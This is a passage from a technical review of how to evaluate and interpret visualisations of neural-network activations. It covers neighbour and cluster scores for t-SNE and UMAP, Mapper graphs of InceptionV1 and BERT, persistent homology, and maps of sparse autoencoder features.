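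With ten points and $k = 2$, the worst possible map would give every point its two most distant points as neighbours, with ranks 8 and 9. The penalties would be 6 and 7 for each point, or 130 in total. If five points each have one false neighbour with a true rank of 6, each false neighbour adds a penalty of 4, so trustworthiness is 1 − 20/130, or about 0.85. Recall is 0.75, because five of the 20 neighbours are wrong.

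A trustworthiness of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, since scattering the ten points at random would score about 0.52 on average. False neighbours can also lower the score very little in large datasets. With a million points and $k = 15$, a map on which every neighbour is false but has a true rank of about 1,000 still scores 0.999, although its recall is zero. Such errors may not matter when looking for broad regions of fur, but they would matter when studying a group of 50 vectors. Reporting recall as well, for several values of $k$, helps show whether a map preserves close neighbours or only broad regions.

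### Distances and clusters

Other measures compare the distances between all pairs of points. Normalized stress adds up the squared differences between original distances and map distances, then divides by the sum of the squared original distances. The result depends on the scale of the map. A map that doubles every original distance has the right shape but a stress of 1, the same as a map that puts all the points in one place. Rescaling the map first, or comparing only the order of the distances, avoids this problem.

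Neighbour scores can fail to reflect changes to clusters. If a map doubles the gap between two distant clusters, every point may keep the same nearest neighbours, so trustworthiness and continuity stay the same. Many researchers therefore colour the points by class and check whether each colour forms a separate cluster, or compute a silhouette score from the classes.

Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023) object in *Classes are not Clusters* that classes may not form clusters in the original data. For example, at an early layer of InceptionV1, patches of fur from two dog breeds may have nearly the same activations. An accurate map would mix them, but a silhouette score based on breed would be higher for a map that separated them.

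Their alternative measures how well each pair of classes separates in both spaces. If $s_{ab}$ is the separation of classes $a$ and $b$ in the original space, from 0 to 1, and $\hat s_{ab}$ is their separation on the map, then

$$\text{Label-T} = 1-\operatorname{avg}\,\max(0,\,s_{ab}-\hat s_{ab}), \qquad \text{Label-C} = 1-\operatorname{avg}\,\max(0,\,\hat s_{ab}-s_{ab})$$

The averages include all pairs of classes. Suppose three pairs have separations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in the original space and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 on the map. The first pair lost 0.3, so Label-T is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90. The second gained 0.4, so Label-C is 1 − 0.4/3 ≈ 0.87. A low Label-T means the map merges classes, and a low Label-C means it exaggerates their separation.

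In one test, Jeon and colleagues kept a map of six separate discs fixed while they gradually merged the six corresponding balls in 100 dimensions. Label-C correctly fell, but the silhouette score stayed the same because it uses only the positions on the map. In the opposite test, they merged the discs and kept the balls apart. Label-T fell and Label-C did not. Trustworthiness and continuity both fell, so they did not identify the type of error.

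Jeon and colleagues require that a separation score stay the same when every distance grows by the same constant, as can happen with extra dimensions. But such a score will largely miss the exaggerated gaps in a t-SNE map of an "impostor" dataset like the one Bergam and colleagues built.

The versions of Label-T and Label-C that Jeon and colleagues recommend also rely on class centres. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, show how this can fail with points on five nested spheres. All five spheres have the same centre, and as a result the label-based scores were best for a random layout. The silhouette score was best for a UMAP map that turned each sphere into a separate blob.

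Their index uses angles instead. It takes a point $i$ in one class and two points $j$ and $k$ in another, and compares the angle at $i$ in the original space, $\theta$, with the angle on the map, $\hat\theta$:

$$\text{CADI} = \operatorname{avg}\,\big(\cos\theta_{jik}-\cos\hat\theta_{jik}\big)^2$$

If two points are at right angles as seen from $i$ but only 60° apart on the map, they contribute $(0-0.5)^2 = 0.25$. A perfect map scores 0. The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of points, so Gunaratne and colleagues sample 40 triples per point. The index still requires a meaningful division into classes, and they warn that an unrelated division makes the index uninterpretable.

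All these scores are better for comparing maps than for deciding whether one map is good enough, because the best score a flat map can reach for a given dataset is usually unknown. For example, if many points were all equally far apart, every angle would be 60°, and no flat map could reach a CADI of 0.

### The dispute over maps of cells

One argument about these measures comes from biology, where a cell's data are the activity levels of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space with its 30 nearest on t-SNE and UMAP maps. It used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of cells on the two lists that appear on only one of them. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to about 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

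The maps also distorted larger relationships. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance. The rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original rankings. In groups of cells that were originally about equally far apart, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold.

These errors could reverse a conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells twice, using a different program each time. The sets were about equally well mixed in the original space both times, but UMAP showed them as well mixed in one result and separate in the other.

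Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping some of the original distances. The elephant matched t-SNE and UMAP on scores for the distances between cell types and the spread within them. They concluded that such maps are counter-productive for exploring data, and recommended measuring each property of interest directly in more than two dimensions.

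Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but argued that both scores measure only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They added scores for neighbours and clusters on the same three datasets. Predictions of a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map were correct more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA. Nearest-neighbour recall was between 15% and 40% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two. Silhouette scores differed by more than 0.3 between the two pairs.

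Recall of 15% is still low, but with 10,000 cells a random layout would average about 0.1%. Most of a cell's neighbours change on the map, but the new ones are usually of the same type. The cell types came from clustering, which could favour maps that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated cells of known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

Lause and colleagues refute the claim that these maps are as arbitrary as one shaped like an elephant, but they say that they left aside the rest of Chari and Pachter's evidence, including the two merged datasets. They also found that silhouette scores were much higher on the maps than in the original space. They attribute this to the effect of high dimensions on distances, but the maps could also have raised the scores by exaggerating the gaps between groups.

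Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis, but they disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploration. That depends on how many useful hypotheses researchers get from a map for each false one, which distortion scores don't measure.

### How researchers use the maps

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, side with exploration. They compare a map to a microscope or telescope, which can reveal something nobody thought to look for, and they want researchers to test each resulting hypothesis separately. In their own work, maps had exposed clusters of retracted papers, mislabelled data and duplicate samples. The 21 authors include a creator of UMAP and an author of the reply to Chari and Pachter, so this is not a neutral verdict. They do recommend that anyone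 who relies heavily on a map report a score such as the share of preserved neighbours, along with any other methods and settings they tried.

In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) still calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration, but warns that people who do not understand it can easily misread the results.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider these methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances between points or clusters, the density of a cluster, or how well classes separate. By this standard, someone can use the InceptionV1 atlas to look for a group of wheels, but not to measure how much animals differ from text. The papers often used t-SNE and UMAP for tasks the review considers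 unsuitable, and 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

The review's approval of outlier detection is questionable. It is based partly on a study of how well people perform the task, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is. The review also judges each use by the method alone, because almost none of the papers reported their settings.

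Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these maps. Three had chosen UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticize a less familiar method. The team then interviewed eight specialists about why published warnings have had so little effect.

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) looked outside computer science. They analysed citations in 21,249 papers and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Misinterpretation was common in these fields too. Some researchers checked that a map showed groups they already knew about, then used it to look for new ones. But a map that correctly separates cats from cars can still split the cats into two groups when the data contains no such division.

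### Stability and its limits

Another test is to remake the map and see what changes. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. Some maps hardly changed, while others varied a lot. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

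A map that barely changes between runs can still be wrong. When Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP repeatedly on points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters, it produced almost the same picture every time, with the same false patches of high and low density. A new random seed does not change the data, so UMAP can reproduce chance patterns in one sample on every run. Adding 1% or 5% noise before each run reduced the false structure with little effect on the average quality scores. Larger amounts damaged local neighbourhoods.

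To combine the runs, they rotate and rescale the maps to match one another and take the median position of each point. They also tried several ways to display the variation, such as an ellipse around each point to show how far it moved and a row of contrasting maps to show whether whole clusters appeared or vanished. They have not yet tested which display best prevents misreading.

Hasan and colleagues test how sensitive a method is to leaving out some of the data, adding outliers and adding noise. A method can withstand one of these changes and fail under another. They recompute scores such as trustworthiness for each altered dataset instead of comparing the positions of points, so they can include changes that add or remove points. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) uses a leave-one-out approach to extend a map from its fixed set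 of points to the whole input space, so that researchers can study where the map is discontinuous.

### Locating the source of an error

If an expected cluster is missing from a map, the data may not contain it, or the layout may have hidden it. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate these cases in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* by examining the weighted graph of neighbours before the program draws the map. A point's precision is the share of its total edge weight that leads to points with the same label. Its recall, used here in a different sense from above, reflects how many of the points with its label it is connected to.

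Suppose a point has edges with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and only the last leads to another class. Its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If precision is low throughout a class, t-SNE or UMAP is unlikely to separate that class, whatever the layout. If precision and recall are high but the class still appears in pieces, the layout is probably the cause. The check relies on class labels, and classes may not be clusters.

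Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, explain the position of a single point. Their method finds the matrix $J$ that best predicts how small differences between nearby original vectors become differences on the map. With three neurons, the result might be

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Around this point, the map doubles differences in the first neuron, halves those in the second and removes those in the third. The method calculates both the distortion and each neuron's importance using a singular value decomposition, which splits $J$ into its main directions and the amount of stretching along each.

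This assumes that the map is smooth near the point, which is false where t-SNE or UMAP has split a group. For a layer of 512 neurons, it also needs at least 512 neighbours to determine $J$ without further assumptions, and some of them may be too far from the point to be local.

### Testing a cluster seen on a map

In Gilboa and Gur-Ari's map of a wide digit network, 4s with a closed top formed a group within the 4s. The following steps would test whether this group also exists in the layer's 2,048-dimensional activation space and whether the network uses it. The numbers are made up.

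1. Label the inputs without the map. People who have not seen the map sort 2,000 images of 4s into open and closed. The researchers explore one half and set the other aside. If they instead labelled as "closed" whatever lay inside the island, the test would be circular.

2. Recompute the neighbours in the original space. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images in the first half are closed. If the top made no difference, about 30% of a closed 4's neighbours would be closed. If the figure is 80% on the map but 32% in the original space, the layout created the group. If it is 80% in both, the layer does place closed 4s near one another. They could still be one end of a continuum, so the researchers also check whether nearly closed 4s fill the space between the two kinds.

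3. Vary the seeds and settings. The researchers make maps with several perplexities, several starting positions and different random subsets of the images, and compute the same percentage on each. A group that appears only at a perplexity of 5 deserves little confidence.

4. Compare with structureless data. Shuffling each neuron's activations across the images destroys all relations between neurons, so almost any real layer will look more structured than the result. A stricter comparison uses a single Gaussian with the same averages and covariances as the neurons' totals before ReLU, and then applies ReLU. If maps of these random vectors have equally distinct islands, the original island is weak evidence. Shuffling the labels "open" and "closed" shows how far the percentage in step 2 could rise by chance.

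5. Test on held-out inputs. With 1,000 points in 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. The researchers therefore fit a boundary to the first half and apply it unchanged to the second. Always answering "open" would be right about 70% of the time, so 72% would be a poor result and 95% a good one.

6. Intervene on the input and the model. The researchers add a short stroke that closes the top of an open 4 and, as a control, add an equally long stroke elsewhere. If only the first moves the activation vector across the boundary, the layer responds to the closed top and not just to extra ink. They then subtract from each closed 4's vector the difference between the average closed and average open vectors, and pass the result to the last layer. For comparison, they subtract random vectors of the same length.

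A closed 4 resembles a 9, so the subtraction might lower the logit for 9 relative to the logit for 4. The last layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the subtraction changes each logit by the same amount for every image. The researchers can compare this change with the usual gap between the two logits. If the change is negligible, the group may still be real, but the network does not use this difference to tell 4s from 9s. That result would fit Gilboa and Gur-Ari's hypothesis that wide networks keep information their task does not require.

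## Mapper graphs: summarizing the shape of activations without flattening them

A cluster on a flat map needs checking because the projection may have created it. Mapper, a method that Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson published in 2007, avoids the projection by clustering the activation vectors in the original space and connecting clusters that share vectors. Only the nodes and edges of the resulting graph come from the data, so the distance between two nodes on a screen has no meaning.

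### How Mapper builds a graph

Mapper has four steps:

1. Choose a lens, which is a function that assigns one number to every point.
2. Cover the range of these numbers with overlapping intervals.
3. For each interval, take the points whose numbers fall inside it and cluster them by their distances in the original space. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes if their clusters have at least one point in common.

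*TopoAct* illustrates this with points scattered along a slightly noisy circle. The lens is each point's distance from the lowest point, and its range is covered by three intervals with a 30% overlap. If the circle has a radius of 1, the distances run from 0 to 2, and the intervals are as follows.

| Interval | Points inside it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.83 | an arc at the bottom | 1 |
| 0.58 to 1.42 | an arc on the left and an arc on the right | 2 |
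| 1.17 to 2 | an arc at the top | 1 |

A point at a distance of 0.7 lies in both lower intervals, so the bottom arc shares points with each side arc. Points at a distance of 1.3 connect the side arcs to the top arc in the same way. The graph is a ring of four nodes, which matches the shape of the data. The left and right sides have the same lens values, but clustering by original position keeps them apart.

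Every setting can change this result. If the intervals don't overlap, the four nodes have no edges. With a single interval, there is only one node. The two side arcs are about 1.1 apart at their closest, so a clustering program that joins points up to 1.2 apart would merge them. The ring would then become a chain of three nodes.

The lens matters as much as the other settings. If the lens were distance from the circle's centre, every point would have a value near 1, differing only by noise. Each interval would contain points from all around the circle, which would form one cluster, and the graph would again be a chain. The usual lens for activation vectors is their length, or distance from the origin, so a ring of activation vectors centred on the origin would not appear as a ring.

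### Ball mapper

Ball mapper doesn't use a lens. It covers the data with balls of equal radius, makes each ball a node, and joins two nodes if their balls share a data point. On the same circle, six evenly spaced balls with a radius of 0.6 give a ring of six nodes. With a radius slightly above 2, one ball covers the whole circle, so the graph is a single node.

The radius is the only setting, but it applies everywhere, so a value that suits a dense region may break a sparse one into isolated pieces. Each node is a ball containing only points near its centre, whereas a node in ordinary Mapper is a cluster that can be long and curved.

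Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) offer both ordinary Mapper and ball mapper for exploring language models in *Explainable Mapper*, but they mostly use ordinary Mapper, which they consider better supported by theory. In their examples, ball mapper grouped words into components (sets of connected nodes) similar to ordinary Mapper's, but the connections inside them were more tangled.

### Branches and loops in InceptionV1

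*TopoAct* applied Mapper to nine layers of InceptionV1. For each layer, it used 300,000 activation vectors, one from a random position in each of 300,000 ImageNet photographs. The lens was the length of the vector,

$$f(h) = \lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_n^2}$$

with 70 intervals that overlapped by 20%, 30% or 50%. The clustering program was DBSCAN, set to treat a region as dense if there are at least five points within a chosen radius. *TopoAct* tried a radius of 1,000 at every layer, and also a separate radius for each layer, from 260 at mixed5b to 1,750 at mixed4a. To choose the separate values, it sorted the points' distances to their fifth nearest neighbours and looked for the bend in the curve. With three overlaps and two kinds of radius, there are six graphs per layer.

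One graph of mixed4c splits into two branches at a node of 381 vectors. The most common classes in that node are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", whose photographs show faces. The rugby and elephant photographs also show legs. Along one branch, the generated pictures resemble animal legs, and the classes are mainly dogs and horses. Along the other, the pictures resemble distorted human faces. The class names there don't suggest people, but the photographs contain people, often in close-up.

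*TopoAct* found similar splits between bird faces and mammal faces at mixed5a, and between wheels and tyre treads at mixed4c.

*TopoAct* also found loops. At mixed4d, six clusters of dogs, foxes and other mammals form a ring. In order around the ring, their pictures seem to show fur on the body, fur around the nose, ears (in two clusters), an unclear mixture, and eyes and noses. A ring at mixed5a includes the faces, bodies and legs of birds. One of its clusters also contains leopards and jaguars, apparently because the texture of their coats resembles partridge plumage. The paper suggests that branches separate different kinds of feature, while some loops connect different aspects of the same kind of object.

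### Checking the leg and face branches

*TopoAct* used PCA to check whether the split between legs and faces was real. Each branch extended in its own direction on a PCA map of only the vectors in the two branches, but the branches were not visible on a map of all 300,000 vectors. *TopoAct* then ran PCA on the roughly 86,000 vectors inside the smallest box in activation space that contained the branches. The branch vectors formed clusters that were separable from the rest, and *TopoAct* concludes that the split is not spurious.

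The check does show that these vectors differ from others in the same part of activation space, but that part is large. The box contains 29% of the sample, and in a 512-dimensional box with equal sides, the distance between opposite corners is almost 23 times the length of a side. Many of the 86,000 vectors may therefore be far from either branch. It is also unsurprising that the two groups look separate on a PCA map, since a clustering program had already separated them.

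The researchers also chose this example because it looked interesting, then tested it on the same vectors. A stronger test would use a new sample, with a different position from each photograph, to rebuild the graph under all six combinations of settings and count how many of the six graphs contain a split between legs and faces.

On t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer, the vectors from the two branches were scattered over the whole plane. *TopoAct* presents the branches as structure that the flat maps missed, which may well be right. But both methods try to keep near neighbours together, so many vectors in a branch may instead never have been close neighbours. DBSCAN can put two distant vectors in one cluster if a chain of others connects them. To help decide between these explanations, one could count how many of each vector's nearest neighbours in the original space belong to the same branch.

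### Is a Mapper graph more faithful than an atlas?

*TopoAct* argues that its graphs preserve more neighbourhood structure than activation atlases do, because an atlas averages vectors that share a cell on a flat map. This is a real advantage, since two vectors far apart in activation space can't end up in the same node just because UMAP put them in the same place.

However, avoiding one source of distortion doesn't prove the result is more accurate overall. *TopoAct* doesn't measure how varied the vectors in a node are, or compare them with those in an atlas cell. The pictures of its nodes also come from averages, so they can blend patterns as an atlas cell can.

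The lens also separates vectors that an atlas may keep together. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) represent the same pattern at different strengths. Their lengths are 5 and 10, so they would probably fall in different intervals and different nodes. UMAP would treat them as identical if it compared angles, as in the *Simple Activation Atlas* notebook. Their pictures would also be the same. Some of the change along a branch may therefore be in the strength of a pattern rather than its content.

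Clusters range from a handful of vectors to thousands, because the intervals have equal width while the lengths of the vectors follow a bell curve with long tails. *TopoAct* acknowledges that the large clusters are hard to interpret, since their three most common classes may not represent the rest. It also notes that its examples come from relatively small clusters. The node where legs and faces split, for example, contains about 0.13% of the sample. The examples therefore reveal little about what the large clusters represent. Intervals that each contain the same number of vectors would even out the sizes, but *TopoAct* leaves this for future work.

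Users also have much freedom in choosing the settings. *TopoAct* made graphs of ResNet-18, a classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and found a split between horses and deer in the last layer with 40 intervals and a 20% overlap. It found a split between frogs and cats in the same layer with 100 intervals and a 40% overlap. The paper warns that users may adjust the settings until they see what they want to see, and that this will remain a risk until someone finds a good automatic way to choose them.

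### Measuring how well classes separate

Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, replaced some of the visual judgement with numbers. They used ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and again took vector length as the lens. They measured the purity of each node, each vector and each class:

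$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{c_i}, \qquad \beta_x = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i\,\ni\,x}\alpha_i, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x\,\in\,k}\beta_x$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of classes in node $i$, $n_x$ is the number of nodes that contain vector $x$, and $N_k$ is the number of vectors from class $k$. A node with only deer has a purity of 1, and one with deer and horses has a purity of 0.5. A deer vector that belongs to both nodes has a purity of 0.75. The purity of the class "deer" is the average over all deer vectors.

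Purity generally increased with depth, but it stayed below 0.6 for every class at all the layers shown. In the last convolutional layer, the graph had a centre of mixed nodes with shorter vectors and single-class branches with longer ones. The branches were less distinct in earlier layers.

A node with 99 deer and one horse has the same purity as one with 50 of each, so a few stray vectors can make a well-separated class look mixed. Small nodes also tend to have higher purity. If the ten classes were assigned at random, a node of five vectors would contain about four classes on average and have a purity of roughly 0.25, while a node of 50 would usually contain all ten and have a purity of 0.1. Some of the rise in purity with depth could therefore come from a change in node sizes. Shuffling the class labels and recalculating purity would show how much.

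Purvine and colleagues also compared graphs made from one random position per image with graphs made from every position, and found similar branches. This supports *TopoAct*'s use of one position per image. But they judged the similarity by eye and fitted the clustering radius separately for each graph. At layer 15, for example, the radius was 4.22 for the random sample and 2.50 for the full set.

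When Purvine and colleagues used only the position in each image that covered the most foreground, the classes already formed clear branches at layer 15, one layer before the last. Background positions also gave clear branches at that layer. They infer that the background probably plays an important role in separating classes. Another possible explanation is that a position so deep in the network covers a large part of a small image, so one they counted as background may still include some of the object.

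Similar branches appeared in the last layers of four networks, including InceptionV1, on ten ImageNet classes. The pattern is therefore not limited to one network, but some similarity is expected because a network's last layers should separate the classes it was trained to recognize.

### Words in context

*TopoAct* also made graphs of BERT, a language model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. The researchers ran 4,780 sentences through the model and, at each of its 12 layers, recorded a vector of 768 numbers for each of about 82,000 tokens. They interpreted the graphs with a specialist in language processing.

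In the last layer, a chain of nodes containing "me" and "my" splits into a branch for each word. The "my" branch includes the "me" in "riding on me bike", which is dialect for "my", so the model seems to have placed the word by its role in the sentence and not just by its spelling. At layer 9, the word "in" appears in two branches, one for time and one for place. At layer 3, a group of adjectives splits into words for size, such as "bigger", and words for quality, such as "better".

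These examples are easier to check than pictures of fur, because anyone can read the sentences. But the researchers selected them from many graphs, built with 80 to 100 intervals and different distance measures. They don't report how many branches had no clear meaning, though they mention that some clusters looked noisy.

A later tool, TopoBERT, used Mapper to follow BERT through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. According to *TopoAlign* (2026), it also used vector length as the lens, with 50 intervals and a 50% overlap. Yan and colleagues report that TopoBERT's graphs included a path along which a word gradually moved from the start of the sentence to later positions, and some clusters that contained the same word with different meanings.

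Rair, Goupil and colleagues (*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, 2025) studied another fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-Large, on text that people had labelled as offensive or not. More than 98% of the connected components in their graph had a purity of at least 90%. The regions matched the model's predictions even for text on which annotators disagreed. This match is partly expected because the model computes its predictions from these representations, but it suggests that the model places ambiguous text firmly on the offensive or non-offensive side.

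### Explanations written by a language model

Reading every sentence in a graph takes a long time, so *Explainable Mapper* uses GPT-4o to write explanations of the graph's parts and then help test them. Yan and colleagues call these two roles agents, although each follows fixed prompts and does no planning.

The explanation agent receives the words in a node, along with their sentences, and writes a summary of up to 50 words. It can also describe an edge, a path between two nodes or a whole component, and compare two parts of the same type. The verification agent then tests the summary:

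1. Write five variants of each sentence that keep the word of interest but replace another word or rephrase the rest.
2. Run the variants through the model under study.
3. Keep a variant only if the word's new vector is closer, on average, to the node's vectors than those vectors are to one another.
4. Summarize the variants that remain, and measure how similar the new summary is to the original.

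A high score means the summary is stable under small changes in wording, but Yan and colleagues emphasize that it doesn't mean the summary is correct. A vague summary such as "words used in economic contexts" could easily score well, because almost any rewording would leave it true. The filter in step 3 also discards variants that the model treats differently, which might reveal what the summary misses.

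In BERT fine-tuned to classify the meanings of prepositions, the graphs showed how activations for the word "since" changed across layers. In layer 1, its uses for time and for cause were mixed. By layer 6, they lay along a path from one meaning to the other, and by layer 12 they were in separate components. The final separation is expected because the model was trained to tell such meanings apart, but the graphs also show the intermediate stages.

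PCA, UMAP and Mapper gave different pictures of the same layer 4 vectors for six possessive pronouns. PCA mixed "my", "your" and "our" in one region and "her", "his" and "their" in another. UMAP split the six words into five mostly separate clusters. The Mapper graph showed one connected component that gradually divided into nodes for each word. Its overlapping nodes show that the words are connected at the chosen clustering radius, so at least by that standard, the white space on the UMAP map exaggerates their separation.

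The first version of *Explainable Mapper* (2025) evaluated its method by replicating earlier findings about BERT. For the 2026 version, Yan and colleagues also observed six experts for 90 minutes each. All worked regularly with such vectors, but none had used Mapper before. In 26 cases where an expert consulted the agents, the expert accepted the explanation 19 times, rejected it three times, and reached no clear verdict four times.

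The supplement by Yan and colleagues lists all 26 cases, including what the expert thought beforehand. Experts who already had a specific interpretation accepted the explanation in four of seven cases and rejected it in two. Those with only a general idea, or none, accepted it in 15 of 19 cases and rejected it in one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people may accept an explanation more readily when they have nothing to compare it with, so acceptance is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate.

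In one rejected case, an expert compared two components containing the word "resources". The agent described one as about "abundance or lack" and the other as about "scarcity", and the expert found these descriptions hard to tell apart. The explanation had a stability score of 0.92. The expert had expected one component to be about island countries and the other about countries on land, but after rereading the sentences, found islands in both and began to doubt that interpretation too.

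### How stable the graphs are

Mapper has some mathematical guarantees. *TopoAct* cites a proof by Brown and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, graphs from two samples of the same distribution will be close. Carrière and colleagues derived a way to choose the settings, also under assumptions about how the data are distributed. *TopoAct* points out that nobody can verify these assumptions for activation vectors, or show that 300,000 vectors are enough.

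The experiments gave mixed results. When Purvine and colleagues added a little random noise to the images, the graphs of the last layer hardly changed. With more noise the branches faded, as one would expect if the network was also getting worse at recognizing the images.

Changing the number of intervals had a larger effect in *Explainable Mapper*. With 20 intervals, three categories of meaning in the fine-tuned BERT were in one component. With 50, one of them separated, and with 80, all three were almost completely separate. The vectors were the same each time, so whether two groups are connected depends on the scale, and a single graph can't show this for all scales.

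Loops need particular caution because they can appear even when the data has no hole. Suppose the points fill a disc and the lens is their height. If a thin strip of the middle interval happens to contain few points, DBSCAN may split that interval into left and right clusters. The intervals above and below remain whole, so the graph is a ring of four nodes, as it is for the circle. Yan and colleagues leave loops out of their analysis because earlier work showed that small ones can be artifacts. *TopoAct*'s rings of body parts have only six nodes each, and the paper reports no test that would rule out an artifact.

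### Persistent homology

Persistent homology, another tool from topology, measures the range of scales over which each hole survives. It needs no lens or intervals. It connects every pair of points that are at most a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present (and the corresponding shapes in higher dimensions), and records when each hole appears and disappears as $\varepsilon$ grows.

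Six points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are separate pieces when $\varepsilon$ is below 1. At 1, each point connects to its two neighbours and a loop appears. At about 1.73, points two steps apart also connect, and the resulting triangles fill the loop. The loop is born at 1 and dies at about 1.73. A hole caused by a thin strip with few points usually dies soon after it is born. A persistence diagram lists these births and deaths, and can include separate pieces, loops and hollow bubbles. It doesn't describe what the points around a hole represent, so it complements a Mapper graph instead of replacing it.

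A survey by Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, divides research on the topology of neural networks into four areas and finds that internal representations, including activations, are the most studied.

Purvine and colleagues used persistence diagrams to compare layers of ResNet-18. At each layer, they took the longest activation vector from each of 1,000 test images and computed a diagram from these vectors. They then measured the distances between the layers' diagrams. They repeated this for 100 copies of the network trained from different random starting points. The distances between layers within one copy had an average correlation of about 0.91 with the distances between that copy's layers and another copy's layers. They conclude that the underlying shapes hardly depend on the training run.

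However, the same measure failed a test of its sensitivity to damage. Purvine and colleagues removed more and more of a layer's main directions of variation and compared its diagram with the original. A serious loss should change the diagram more than the difference between two training runs does, but it did not do so reliably, and the measure's sensitivity varied greatly with the depth of the layer. Some of the agreement between training runs may therefore reflect how much the diagrams leave out. Purvine and colleagues suspect that taking only one vector per image is partly to blame, but they needed a small sample because persistent homology takes a lot of computation.

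## Maps of sparse autoencoder features in language models

A map of SAE features shows the directions that an SAE has learned, whereas atlases, Mapper graphs and persistence diagrams describe the activation vectors of a sample of inputs. The map has one point per feature, so running more text through the model adds no points. Its crowded regions contain many similar features, each of which may rarely be active, while those of an atlas contain patterns that are common in the sample.

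In 2023, Bricken and colleagues drew a map of this kind for their one-layer language model. It shows the 4,096 features of one SAE and the 512 features of a smaller one on the same plane. They can be plotted together because both SAEs were trained on activations from the same layer, so their feature directions lie in the same space.

### From decoder vectors to a labeled map

To make such a map, researchers usually:

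1. Take each feature's decoder vector and divide it by its length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.
3. Project the vectors onto the plane, usually with UMAP.
4. Group the features into clusters.
5. Label the features and clusters, often with a language model.

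For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) all have length 1. The third has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second, so the second is its nearest neighbour.

Some features are never active in the sampled text, so they have no examples to base a label on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2%, 35% and 65% of these features, respectively, were never active. A map of the largest SAE would therefore include about 22 million points with no examples to explain them, unless its makers removed them.

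In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) studied classifiers that detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. Instead of giving each SAE feature a written label, they assigned it to the topic on which it was most active on average. This can hide near ties between topics. A feature that averages 0.31 on posts about family and 0.30 on posts about money gets the same label as one that averages 0.9 and 0.1. Ghanadian and colleagues used UMAP only for exploration. They also measured the angle between the average representations of posts on a topic and of unrelated posts, which shows how well the model separates the posts but doesn't test whether a cluster of features on the map is real.

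*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The map colours the features by cluster, and a language model named the clusters. Many of the features concern programming, which probably reflects the training data. The paper doesn't specify which vectors UMAP took as input, so it's unclear what closeness on the map means.

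### Three kinds of closeness

Researchers can place features on a map by their decoder directions, by how often they are active together, or by the text of their explanations. Two features from Bricken and colleagues' model show how these methods can give different layouts. Both respond to "the", one in texts on machine learning, where it makes words like "dataset" more likely, and the other in abstract algebra, where it makes words like "quotient" more likely. Their directions may be similar because both predict nouns, and their explanations would be similar too. But few documents cover both subjects, so the two features would rarely be active together. A feature for the names of neural networks would often be active in the same documents as the machine-learning "the" feature, even if its direction and explanation were quite different.

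### Feature splitting

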